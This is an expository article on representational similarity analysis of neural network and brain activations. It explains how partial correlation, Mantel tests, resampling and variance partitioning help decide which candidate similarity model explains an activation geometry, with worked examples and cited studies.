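# Deciding which similarity structure explains a neural network's activations: partial correlation, variance partitioning and controlled stimuli

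## Activation geometries, candidate models and confounds

Representational similarity analysis is a method for studying neural networks, artificial or biological, by comparing their responses to different stimuli. A researcher presents a set of stimuli, such as photographs, sounds or words, records the network's response to each, and tabulates how different the responses are for every pair. The researcher then compares this table with the tables that rival hypotheses predict. One hypothesis might predict similar responses to stimuli with the same meaning, while another predicts similar responses to stimuli with the same outline. The main difficulty is that rival hypotheses often predict nearly the same table.

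### From responses to a dissimilarity matrix

An artificial neural network consists of units in successive layers. Each unit turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. The activations of one layer's units in response to an image, listed in a fixed order, form a response vector. A brain area's response also forms a vector, with one number per neuron or, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), one per voxel, a small cube of tissue in which the scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity.

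Take four images, of a cat, a dog, a hammer and a wrench, and an absurdly small layer of two units. Suppose that the cat produces the activations (0, 0), the dog (0, 3), the hammer (4, 0) and the wrench (4, 3). On a sheet of paper with one axis for each unit, these are the corners of a rectangle. The straight-line or Euclidean distance between two corners is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so that the cat and the wrench lie √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. The distances for all pairs make up the dissimilarity matrix:

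| | cat | dog | hammer | wrench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| hammer | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| wrench | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The diagonal is all zeros, since each stimulus is at zero distance from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper, so all the information is in the six entries above the diagonal. In general, *n* stimuli give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such entries, or 4,186 for a set of 92 images.

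The activation geometry is the pattern of distances that the matrix records. The matrix contains only these distances, so sliding or turning the rectangle on the page would change every activation but leave the matrix the same. Schütt and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* that the distance matrix abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. The geometry also depends on how distance is measured. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists two common alternatives to the Euclidean distance. The correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two response vectors. It ignores overall response strength, so two stimuli that excite the same units in the same proportions, one weakly and one strongly, have a distance of zero. The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after rescaling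 to even out the noise across units or voxels.

Representational similarity analysis discards detail deliberately, so that different systems can be compared. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to connect three branches of neuroscience: measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational Geometry*, point out that matching a model's units to a brain's voxels, or one person's voxels to another's, is difficult and generally takes a separate experiment. Two dissimilarity matrices for the same stimuli have the same rows and columns whatever systems they describe, so they can be compared directly. The 2008 paper, which drew on older psychological research on similarity judgements, demonstrated this by relating fMRI responses in early visual cortex and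 the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, to computational models of widely differing complexity.

Researchers now apply the same procedure to artificial networks, sometimes alongside brain data. *THINGSvision* (2021) describes a software package that extracts activations from deep networks and computes dissimilarity matrices from them. *Recurrence Affects the Geometry of Visual Representations Across the Ventral Visual Stream* (2025) examines responses to the same 24 objects in fMRI, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of a convolutional network.

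### How a hypothesis becomes a matrix

A candidate model is a dissimilarity matrix that one hypothesis predicts. The simplest kind encodes a category. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, studied animals and inanimate objects. Their category matrix has a 0 for each pair of objects in the same category and a 1 for each pair in different categories. A graded property gives a graded matrix. In *Mapping the Dynamics of Visual Feature Coding* (2024), a stimulus with a contrast of 0.9 has a dissimilarity of 1 to a stimulus at 0.7, 2 to one at 0.5 and 3 to one at 0.3.

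Many hypotheses have no such ready-made scale, so researchers get the numbers from people or other models. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct Contributions of Functional and Deep Neural Network Features to Representational Similarity*, had online workers list the objects in photographs of scenes and the actions people could carry out there. Two scenes are close in the "function" matrix if they allow similar actions. The study's third candidate came from a layer near the top of AlexNet, a vision network trained to sort images into a thousand classes. For words, the usual source is a word embedding, a list of numbers that a program assigns to each word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The distance between two lists can then stand for a difference in meaning. Simpler measures come directly from the images. Researchers can subtract two images pixel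 by pixel or compare their spatial frequencies, which describe how much of each image is fine detail and how much is broad patches of light and dark.

A dissimilarity matrix can also come from behaviour. Proklova and colleagues asked volunteers to find one odd image among fifteen copies of another. The more alike two images look, the longer the search takes, so the inverse of the response time served as the dissimilarity. They ran the experiment with the original photographs, with outline drawings, and with circular patches of surface texture to get separate matrices for overall appearance, outline and texture.

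### Comparing two matrices

To test a candidate model, one correlates the entries above its diagonal with the corresponding entries of the measured matrix. In the example with the cat and the tools, the six measured distances are 3, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 3 (mean 4), and the entries of the category matrix (animal or tool) are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 (mean 2/3). The products of the paired deviations from these means add up to 2. The squared deviations add up to 4 for the measured distances and 4/3 for the category matrix, so the correlation is 2/√(4 × 4/3), or about 0.87.

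With only four stimuli, a correlation of 0.87 can easily arise by chance. A standard check is to shuffle the labels of the stimuli in one matrix, recompute the correlation, and see how often a random labelling does as well. Four stimuli can be ordered in 24 ways, and eight of these keep the cat paired with the dog and the hammer with the wrench. Those eight all give 0.87 again, so a random labelling matches the result one time in three. Larger stimulus sets remove this problem, though more slowly than the number of matrix entries suggests, because the entries are not independent. One odd response to the cat, for example, changes every distance in the cat's row. Schütt and colleagues add that a test that considers only the variation between experimental subjects, as many do, does not justify conclusions about stimuli outside the set.

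The choice of correlation coefficient also affects which model scores best. Nili and colleagues see little reason to expect measured distances to rise in strict proportion to predicted ones, so they recommend comparing only the rank order of the entries. But a category matrix contains many ties, and rank correlation coefficients differ in how they handle ties. In a simulation where the true model was known, Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, gave two simplified category models significantly higher scores than the model that had generated the data. Kendall's τ-a, which counts how many pairs of entries both matrices put in the same order, gave the true model the highest score.

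### Why several candidates fit at once

Suppose volunteers have also rated how different the four objects are in outline and in texture, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are invented, but they reflect the fact that cats and dogs have four legs and fur, while hammers and wrenches have a handle and a metal surface.

| Pair | Measured distance | Category | Outline | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
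| cat, dog | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, hammer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| cat, wrench | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| dog, hammer | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| dog, wrench | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| hammer, wrench | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with measured distance | | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All three candidate models fit about equally well because the category matrix correlates at 0.94 with both the outline matrix and the texture matrix. Animals resemble one another in meaning, outline and texture, so any geometry that separates animals from tools will correlate with all three models. Adding more ordinary animals and tools would make each correlation more precise but would not reduce the overlap. It helps to include pairs for which the models predict different similarities, such as the snake and rope that Proklova and colleagues used, which have nearly the same outline but belong to different categories.

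A second-order confound is a property whose pairwise distances across the stimuli resemble those of the property under study. It is called "second-order" because the resemblance is between two sets of distances, and the properties themselves need not resemble each other in any simple way. If a photographer shot the animals in bright light and the tools in dim light, brightness would be a second-order confound of category. Reversing the lighting would produce the same confound, because the distances would not change. A researcher who looks only for properties that animals have more of will therefore miss some confounds.

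Natural stimuli usually have such confounds. Groen and colleagues give the example of forests, which have many vertical edges and enclosed spaces, and beaches, which are open and have a prominent horizon, so the kind of place, its layout and its spatial frequencies vary together. They cite an earlier fMRI study that compared spatial frequency, apparent distance and semantic properties as explanations of brain responses to photographs of real scenes. All three accounted for the same part of the variation in the responses.

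Any of the three matrices would do if researchers only wanted to predict distances. Usually they want to make a content attribution, the claim that an internal state represents a particular kind of thing, such as object category rather than shape. A correlation of 0.87 isn't enough to support a claim like "This layer encodes whether something is alive", because the claim excludes the rival explanations and the correlation does not. Choosing the matrix with the highest score doesn't solve this. In the table above, it would mean concluding that the layer encodes texture because the texture matrix scored 0.02 higher.

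A significant correlation is even weaker evidence. In the simulation already mentioned, Nili and colleagues based a geometry for 92 images on that of human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. It had one cluster for animate things, one for inanimate things and a smaller one for faces. They added realistic noise to produce twelve artificial subjects and tested a range of candidate models, from simple image features to categories and elaborate computational models. All but one of the candidates correlated significantly with the data, although only one candidate had generated the data. They conclude that explaining some of the variance is a very low bar, and that progress depends on comparing many models with one another.

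### The noise ceiling

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model will not correlate at 1 with a matrix computed from them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that noise. Since nobody has the true model, Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling from the agreement between subjects. For the upper bound, they average all subjects' matrices after suitable rescaling and correlate the average with each subject's own matrix. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes each subject's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's matrix with the average of the others. This slightly underestimates the ceiling because an average over a limited number of people is an imperfect estimate of the truth.

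Proklova and colleagues tested whether outline and texture together account for how different two objects look. A mixture of three parts outline to one part texture correlated at 0.77 with the matrix for overall appearance. A single participant's matrix correlated on average at 0.82 with the mean of the other participants, so the mixture captured nearly everything there was to capture. The example also shows that the best account of a geometry may be a blend of candidates, so asking which one is right may have no good answer.

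The noise ceiling works differently for artificial networks. With any deliberate randomness switched off, a trained network returns the same activations each time it receives the same image, so there is no measurement noise and a correct model should score 1. If the claim is meant to hold for more than one network, variation between networks that differ only in their random starting values can replace variation between people.

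If a candidate model reaches the noise ceiling, that is good evidence that a better model could explain little more. But several models can reach the ceiling, so this doesn't show which one is correct. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, the true model and the two simplified category models all fell within the ceiling when scored with Spearman's coefficient.

Partial correlation measures how strongly two similarity matrices correlate after removing what each shares linearly with a third. It can test one candidate model against another, but only if someone has specified both, and a property that no candidate encodes can produce the same geometry. The question is when we can say that one candidate explains an activation geometry if several candidates correlate with it and with each other.

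## Partial correlation between dissimilarity matrices

Suppose a network's dissimilarity matrix N correlates at 0.40 with a semantic model S and at 0.50 with a visual model V. S predicts large distances between stimuli that differ in meaning, and V predicts large distances between stimuli that look different. The two models correlate at 0.60 with each other, since things that differ in meaning usually look different too. Some of the 0.40 may therefore come from appearance. Partial correlation estimates how much of the association between N and S remains after accounting for V.

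### Correlating the residuals

The method uses linear regression, which finds the straight line that predicts one variable from another with the smallest squared error. A researcher predicts the network's distances from the visual model and keeps the residuals, which are the actual distances minus the predicted ones. A positive residual means that the network separates a pair of stimuli more than the visual model predicts. The researcher then does the same for the semantic distances. The partial correlation of N and S given V, written r(NS.V), is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals.

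For the cat, dog, hammer and wrench, the measured distances correlated at 0.82 with the outline ratings. Controlling for category means regressing both on the category matrix, which predicts the average for each kind of pair. The measured distances average 3 for the two same-category pairs and 4.5 for the four mixed pairs, so the residuals are 0 for the same-category pairs and −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the mixed ones. The outline ratings also average 4.5 over the mixed pairs, with residuals of −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The products of the two sets of residuals over the mixed pairs are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which sum to zero, so outline has a partial correlation of 0 with the measured distances given category. Category has a partial correlation of 0.50 with them given outline.

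There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations. Rescale N, S and V to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which changes none of the correlations. The best prediction of N from V is then r(NV) × V, and the residual N − r(NV) × V has a variance of 1 − r(NV)². The residual of S is S − r(SV) × V, with a variance of 1 − r(SV)². Multiplying out the two residuals and averaging over all pairs of stimuli gives

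r(NS) − r(NV) × r(SV) − r(NV) × r(SV) + r(NV) × r(SV) = r(NS) − r(NV) × r(SV).

This is the covariance of the residuals. Dividing it by their standard deviations turns it into a correlation:

r(NS.V) = (r(NS) − r(NV) × r(SV)) / √((1 − r(NV)²)(1 − r(SV)²))

For the network described at the start, the numerator is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10 and the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.64) ≈ 0.69, so the semantic model's partial correlation is about 0.14. With S and V swapped, the numerator is 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.26 and the denominator is √(0.84 × 0.64) ≈ 0.73, so the visual model's partial correlation is about 0.35.

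The product 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 is the correlation that N and S would have if V were the only thing linking them. The partial correlation of 0.14 therefore means that, among pairs that look equally different, the network places those that differ more in meaning slightly further apart. The 0.35 is the corresponding result for appearance among pairs that differ equally in meaning. Squaring 0.14 gives 0.02, so the semantic model explains about 2% of the variance that the visual model left over. Neither partial correlation is the share of the geometry that is semantic or visual, and dividing up the total explained variance is a different calculation.

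A partial correlation can also have the opposite sign to the ordinary one. If N and S had correlated at 0.20, the numerator would have been −0.10 and the partial correlation −0.14. If the stimuli had been chosen so that S and V were uncorrelated, the partial correlation would have been 0.40/√0.75 ≈ 0.46, higher than the ordinary 0.40, because controlling for V would have removed variance from N but not from S.

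When the candidate and the control are nearly the same matrix, the partial correlation depends on very little data. In the four-object example, category and outline correlate at 0.94, so regressing either on the other leaves only 11% of its variance. Changing one outline rating, for the dog and the wrench, from 5 to 4 raises the ordinary correlation between outline and measured distance from 0.82 to 0.89, and the partial correlation given category from 0 to 0.45.

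### Linearity, additivity and ranks

The calculation assumes that the control has a linear effect on the measured distances and that the effects of the control and the candidate add up. If either assumption fails, some of the control's influence stays in the residuals, and a candidate that correlates with the control can take the credit for it. (Measurement error in the control does the same.)

A semantic model's partial correlation with a network can be high even when the network's geometry depends only on appearance. Suppose four pairs of stimuli have visual dissimilarities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the network's distances are the squares of these, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The best straight line predicts distances of 0, 5, 10 and 15, leaving residuals of 1, −1, −1 and 1. A semantic model that puts only the last pair in different categories has entries 0, 0, 0 and 1. Regressing these on the visual dissimilarities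 leaves residuals of 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, so the semantic model's partial correlation with the network given the visual model is 0.91. This correlation comes entirely from the curve that the straight line missed.

Additivity depends on the distance measure. The squared Euclidean distance between two stimuli is a sum with one term per unit, so if some units respond to meaning and others to appearance, the total is exactly the semantic part plus the visual part. The cat and the wrench differed by 4 on one unit and by 3 on the other, so their squared distance is 16 + 9 = 25. The unsquared distances do not add, because 4 + 3 is 7 but the distance is 5. Squared Mahalanobis distances also sum across sets of neurons, and Schütt and colleagues use this property to justify modelling a measured matrix as a weighted sum of simpler ones.

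Correlation distances do not have this property. Suppose two stimuli produce the activations (1, 2) and (3, 4) in one pair of units, and (3, 4) and (1, 2) in another pair. Within each pair, both responses rise from the first unit to the second, so they correlate perfectly and the correlation distance is 0. Across all four units, the responses are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 1, 2), which correlate at −0.6, so the correlation distance is 1.6, although the distances for the two pairs sum to 0. This happens because a correlation subtracts the mean of each response vector and divides by its spread, and both change when more units are included. The squared Euclidean distances do add up, since they are 8 for each pair and 16 for all four units.

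Even squared Euclidean distances add up only if separate units carry the separate properties. Suppose a single unit responds to both appearance and meaning, and its responses to two stimuli differ by 3 because of appearance and by 2 because of meaning. The squared distance is 25 if the two differences have the same sign and 1 if they have opposite signs. Adding the squared differences gives 9 + 4 = 13, which is wrong in both cases. Such errors may or may not cancel over many units and pairs of stimuli.

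Many researchers replace all the entries with their ranks before computing a partial correlation, which makes it a partial Spearman correlation. Ranking handles a curved relationship between the visual model and the network. If the model's distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the network's are 1, 4, 9 and 16, their ranks are identical, so the visual model fits perfectly and leaves no residual for the semantic model to match. But ranking breaks additivity. Suppose three pairs have visual distances of 1, 2 and 3 and semantic distances of 10, 0 and 5, and the network adds the two to get 11, 2 and 8. The visual ranks are 1, 2 and 3 and the semantic ranks are 3, 1 and 2, so their sums are 4, 3 and 5. The third pair now has the largest sum, although the network separates the first pair most. Ranks therefore suit a single control with a curved effect, while squared distances suit several properties whose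 effects add up. With ranks, category models still benefit from their many ties. Schütt and colleagues now recommend the average Spearman coefficient over random ways of breaking the ties, which a formula gives directly.

### Why 435 pairs are not 435 observations

A set of 30 stimuli gives 435 pairs, which are not independent because each stimulus appears in 29 of them. The usual formula for a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real association) treats the pairs as independent, so a partial correlation of 0.14 gets a p-value of about 0.003. With only 30 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.45. The correct value depends on how strongly distances that share a stimulus are correlated, which the usual formula does not account for.

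The standard remedy is the label-shuffling check from the four-object example, which biologists call the Mantel test. The statistician Nathan Mantel proposed it in 1967 to test whether cancer cases cluster in space and time. His statistic was the sum of the products of corresponding entries, not a correlation. Each shuffle moves whole rows and columns together, so the shuffled matrix keeps the dependence between distances that share a stimulus. The partial Mantel test, which Smouse and colleagues introduced in 1986, shuffles the same way, but its statistic is the partial correlation given a third matrix.

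Biologists have heavily criticised the partial Mantel test, which they use to ask, for example, whether genetic differences between populations follow differences in climate once geographic distance is controlled. Raufaste and Rousset (2001), in *Are Partial Mantel Tests Adequate?*, gave an example in which its p-value did not match the real rate of false positives. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, then measured that rate in simulations. They simulated two independent variables that each varied smoothly over a landscape, so that neighbouring sites had similar values, a property called autocorrelation. Because the variables were independent, a test at the 5% level should have found an association in 5% of the simulations.

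Without autocorrelation, both Mantel tests worked correctly. With strong autocorrelation, they found a false association in 25% to 40% of simulations with 50 sites, and in up to 55% with 200 sites. Controlling for geographic distance with a partial Mantel test barely helped, and four published variants of the shuffling procedure gave the same results. To check that the conditions were not artificial, Guillot and Rousset took the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and simulated a disease that was unrelated to elevation but as patchy as a real parasitic infection there. The partial test found a false association in 27.5% of 200 simulations.

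The error comes from the shuffling, which breaks any link between the two variables, as intended, but also scatters one variable's values across the map and so destroys its smoothness. Two smooth variables often resemble each other by accident, because each has only a few large patches that can happen to line up. Such resemblance is rare once one variable is scattered, so the test compares the real correlation with a range of chance correlations that is too narrow. Regression on geographic distance does not solve this, because it removes a straight-line trend and leaves most of the patches in place. The estimates were not biased, since the partial correlation averaged 0.005 in the worst conditions, but individual estimates fell much further from zero than the test allowed for.

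Stimulus sets can be patchy in the same way. Suppose a set contains ten frames from each of six films, and brightness and the number of people on screen both change little within a film. The two properties may be unrelated in films generally but correlated across these six by chance. Shuffling all 60 frames separately would treat them as 60 independent samples, when the effective number is closer to six. Shuffling whole films would be a better test, though with only six films it would have little power. Guillot and Rousset list other options for spatial data, including shifting one variable along a regular grid without rearranging it, and regression models that include the autocorrelation explicitly.

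Other biologists have since defended part of the method. Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015), in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?*, agree that using it to control for spatial correlation is wrong, because its null hypothesis differs from that of an ordinary correlation analysis. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association between distance*, repeated the simulations with many levels of autocorrelation. The simple and partial tests kept to the 5% false-positive rate when only one of the two variables was autocorrelated. When both were, even moderately, the rate rose above 5%, and the partial test was better than the simple one only for weak autocorrelation.

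Quilodrán and colleagues also looked at the complaint that the Mantel test misses real effects. They simulated 50 objects with two properties that correlated at 0.5 and converted each property into a distance matrix. The matrices correlated at only 0.16 on average, and the test detected the association in 81% of the simulations. When the properties correlated at −0.5, the matrices still correlated positively, at 0.15. When they built a correlation of 0.5 directly into the distances, the matrices correlated at 0.48 and the test always detected the association. They conclude that the test has enough power if the hypothesis is about distances.

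Hypotheses about an activation geometry are about distances, so this answers the complaint about power but not the one about false positives. Guillot and Rousset argue that a distance matrix is only a way of presenting data that come from individual sites, and the same holds for a network's responses to individual stimuli. Researchers choose stimuli, not pairs, so the uncertainty comes from that choice.

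### Generalising over people and stimuli

If a semantic model beats a visual one in nearly every participant, the result may still hold only for the 30 photographs that they all saw. Schütt and colleagues simulated this problem with two models that predicted brain responses equally well over 1,000 stimuli. For each simulated experiment, they drew a smaller set of stimuli and tested whether one model was better. Tests that considered only the variation between participants found a difference far too often, and more often as participants were added, reaching 60% of experiments with 40 participants. On any small set of stimuli, one model will be slightly ahead by luck, and more participants make that lead easier to detect.

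Their solution is a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between experiments by drawing new samples from the data already collected. It draws random samples of participants and of stimuli, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the matrices and scores the models again. When a sample contains the same stimulus twice, the distance between the two copies is zero in every matrix. The procedure leaves these entries out because they would inflate every model's score.

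Resampling participants and stimuli at the same time overestimates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise three times. Let *p* be the variance due to the choice of participants, *s* the variance due to the choice of stimuli and *e* the variance due to measurement noise. The true variance between experiments is *p* + *s* + *e*. Resampling only participants gives about *p* + *e*, resampling only stimuli gives about *s* + *e*, and resampling both gives about *p* + *s* + 3*e*. Doubling the sum of the first two estimates and subtracting the third leaves *p* + *s* + *e*. In simulations based on AlexNet, the corrected variance was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 stimuli. The test declared a wrong layer of the network significantly better than the true one in 0.3% of the simulations, although the layers were different enough that such mistakes were unlikely.

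The same resampling works for a partial correlation, which is recalculated for each new sample of stimuli. A single artificial network involves no participants or measurement noise, so resampling the stimuli is enough. The stimuli have to be a random sample from the population the researcher wants to describe. Ten frames from each of six films are not a random sample of 60 frames, so clustered stimuli are a problem here too.

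### Removing the inputs' similarity from network comparisons

Researchers also compare artificial networks with each other, for instance to find out whether two networks have learned the same features. Similarity among the inputs can confound this comparison. If two photographs are nearly identical pixel by pixel, the early layers of almost any network will respond to them in nearly the same way, even if the network has learned nothing. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to every weight of a trained one. They also took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a copy further trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

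They compared the first layers on 20 CIFAR-10 images with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which reaches 1 when two networks' tables of similarities between the images are the same apart from an overall scale. The two random networks scored 0.99, while the trained network and its retrained copy, which should share many features, scored only 0.95.

Cui and colleagues then computed a similarity matrix from the images themselves and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's matrix. Comparing the remainders gave 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained networks now scored higher, as expected. This method is close to a partial correlation controlling for the input matrix, except that the regression line has to pass through zero. They also applied it to representational similarity analysis (RSA), subtracting the fitted matrix of squared Euclidean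 distances between the images and then taking a Spearman correlation of the remainders. Since the ranking comes after the subtraction, it doesn't affect the additivity of the squared distances.

A larger test paired the ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. The random networks came from either adding noise to the trained weights or shuffling them, and the table gives the result for noise first. A block is a group of two or three layers, and block 1 is nearest the input.

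| Block | CKA | CKA, inputs removed | RSA | RSA, inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The correction helps a great deal in the early blocks but hardly at all from the fifth of the eight blocks onwards. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different classes of images have different features in their late layers, which would leave no similarity to detect. They also say that the effect of the inputs may no longer be additive so deep in the network. Adding squared and higher powers of the input similarity to the regression improved the fit very little, and only in the deeper layers. Subtracting the previous layer's similarity matrix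 instead of the input matrix improved detection in late blocks, but it discards everything the network has computed up to that layer, so the comparison no longer reflects what the whole network does.

Some evidence suggests that the corrected score tracks real differences. Cui and colleagues retrained a language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian texts, and measured each language's similarity to English by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the two apart. The retrained model should stay closer to the original when the language is more like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. On another test, predicting which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted images, the correction only raised the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

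Two networks that both preserve the pixel similarities of their inputs have similar geometries, so ordinary CKA should give them a high score. The corrected score measures only the similarity that the pixels do not explain. You need it to tell whether two networks learned the same thing, but you may not need it to tell whether one network's activations could replace the other's.

### Wall distance and orientation in visual cortex

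Partial correlation can also use several controls at once. The regressions then use all the controls together to predict the measured distances and the candidate's distances. Wu and Li (2026) used this approach in *Three-dimensional scene boundary representations for wall orientation and distance are represented distinctly* to test whether the brain represents the distance and orientation of a room's walls. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs, 2,120 of which showed suitable indoor scenes. Annotators marked edges in each of these scenes, and a geometric method worked out the room's layout. The orientation model was based on the directions of the side walls. The relative distance model was based on how much of the image each side wall filled, because a near wall fills more of it than a far one.

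Photographs of rooms with different layouts also differ in many other ways, so Wu and Li controlled for three further models: one of spatial frequencies and edge directions, one of texture, and one of which objects tend to appear together. They computed a partial Spearman correlation for each model with all the others as controls. The correlation for relative distance remained significant in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3 and in the next stage, hV4. The correlation for orientation remained significant in hV4 and in two areas that respond more to places than to faces or objects, the occipital place area and the parahippocampal place area. The evidence for distance was much stronger, with a test statistic of 9.72 in V1, while the statistics for orientation were between 2.20 and 2.67, just past the threshold for significance. Both models also remained significant when Wu and Li controlled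 for average depth and for two layout models from earlier studies.

Thirty more people then looked at rooms whose true dimensions were known. When they compared the layouts of rooms, both models had significant partial correlations in V1 and the occipital place area. When they compared surface textures, relative distance had significant partial correlations in V1 and the parahippocampal place area, and orientation only in the occipital place area. Because V1 responds strongly to contrast in the centre of the visual field, and rooms with distant walls have space for more objects, Wu and Li added central contrast and clutter to the controls. The layout results remained significant.

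Whether V1 represents distance is less clear. Wu and Li used the rooms' true dimensions to model each wall's distance in metres, but neither this model nor one of average depth correlated significantly with brain activity. After the controls, brain activity still correlated with how much of the picture each wall fills, which is a property of the flat image as much as of the room. Wu and Li accept that the brain may use such relative cues instead of actual distances, and suggest that V1 contributes by dividing the image according to where the walls are. The tests also considered only variation between participants. By the reasoning of Schütt and colleagues, they support conclusions about other people who see these photographs, but conclusions about other rooms would require resampling the photographs too.

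## Unique and shared variance

The partial correlations of 0.14 for the semantic model and 0.35 for the visual model come from separate calculations. They do not measure how much of the network's geometry the two models explain together, or how much of it either model would explain equally well. Variance partitioning, also called commonality analysis, measures both. Researchers fit each candidate model alone, fit all the models together, and calculate the differences in explained variance.

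### Fitting two models alone and together

The explained variance of a regression, R², is the share of the variance in the measured distances that the regression reproduces. For a single candidate model, R² is the squared correlation. The semantic model S correlates at 0.40 with the network's matrix N, so it explains 16% of the variance. The visual model V correlates at 0.50 and explains 25%.

A regression on both models gives each its own weight. With all three matrices rescaled to a variance of 1, the best weight for S is (r(NS) − r(NV) × r(SV))/(1 − r(SV)²) = 0.10/0.64 ≈ 0.156, and the best weight for V is 0.26/0.64 ≈ 0.406. The numerators are the same as in the partial correlations. Multiplying each weight by that model's correlation with N and adding the products gives the joint R², which is 0.156 × 0.40 + 0.406 × 0.50 ≈ 0.266. Three subtractions then divide it up:

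- unique to S = R²(S,V) − R²(V) = 0.266 − 0.250 = 0.016
- unique to V = R²(S,V) − R²(S) = 0.266 − 0.160 = 0.106
- shared = R²(S) + R²(V) − R²(S,V) = 0.160 + 0.250 − 0.266 = 0.144

The shared part is the largest of the three. Over half of what the two models explain belongs to neither of them in particular.

Unique variance is closely related to partial correlation, as Nalborczyk explains in *Making sense of commonality analysis*. Dividing the unique variance of S by the variance that V leaves unexplained gives 0.0156/0.75 ≈ 0.021, the square of the partial correlation of 0.14. Unique variance is a share of all the variance in the geometry, whereas the squared partial correlation is a share of the variance left after the control. The two can differ widely when the control explains most of the variance. If a control explains 0.90 of the variance and a candidate's unique variance is 0.05, the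 candidate's partial correlation is √(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.71.

Unique variance also has no sign. If S had correlated at 0.20 with the network, its partial correlation would have been −0.14, but the joint R² would still have been 0.266 and the unique variance of S 0.016. Someone who saw only the unique variance would credit the semantic model equally in both cases, so the sign of its weight is also worth checking.

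### Seven regressions for three models

With three candidate models, there are seven regressions to run: three with one model, three with two, and one with all of them. For the four objects described earlier, with C for category, O for outline and T for texture, the explained variances are:

| C | O | T | C, O | C, T | O, T | C, O, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.857 |

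These yield seven parts, which add up to 0.857 apart from rounding:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | R²(C,O,T) − R²(O,T) | 0.036 |
| Outline only | R²(C,O,T) − R²(C,T) | 0.057 |
| Texture only | R²(C,O,T) − R²(C,O) | 0.107 |
| Category and outline | R²(C,T) + R²(O,T) − R²(T) − R²(C,O,T) | −0.031 |
| Category and texture | R²(C,O) + R²(O,T) − R²(O) − R²(C,O,T) | 0.047 |
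| Outline and texture | R²(C,O) + R²(C,T) − R²(C) − R²(C,O,T) | −0.057 |
| All three | R²(C) + R²(O) + R²(T) − R²(C,O) − R²(C,T) − R²(O,T) + R²(C,O,T) | 0.697 |

About 81% of the explained variance is common to all three models. Texture has the largest unique part, but this means little with only six distances. Three random predictors would explain about 60% of the variance in six random distances, because the regression has so few points to fit.

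Partitioning variance among *k* models gives 2^*k* − 1 parts. Four models give 15 parts and ten give 1,023, so researchers with many candidate models usually group them into two or three families first.

### Why shared variance is undecided

The shared variance of 0.144 counts toward whichever model enters the regression first, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. If S enters first, it explains 0.160 and V adds 0.106. If V enters first, it explains 0.250 and S adds 0.016.

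Shared variance does not show that the network encodes both properties. If the network responded only to appearance, the semantic model would still have the correlation of 0.30 that appearance alone produces. On its own, it would explain 0.09 of the variance, none of it unique, so the partition would show 0.09 as shared. A network that responds only to meaning would also produce shared variance, as would one that responds to some third property that both models partly track.

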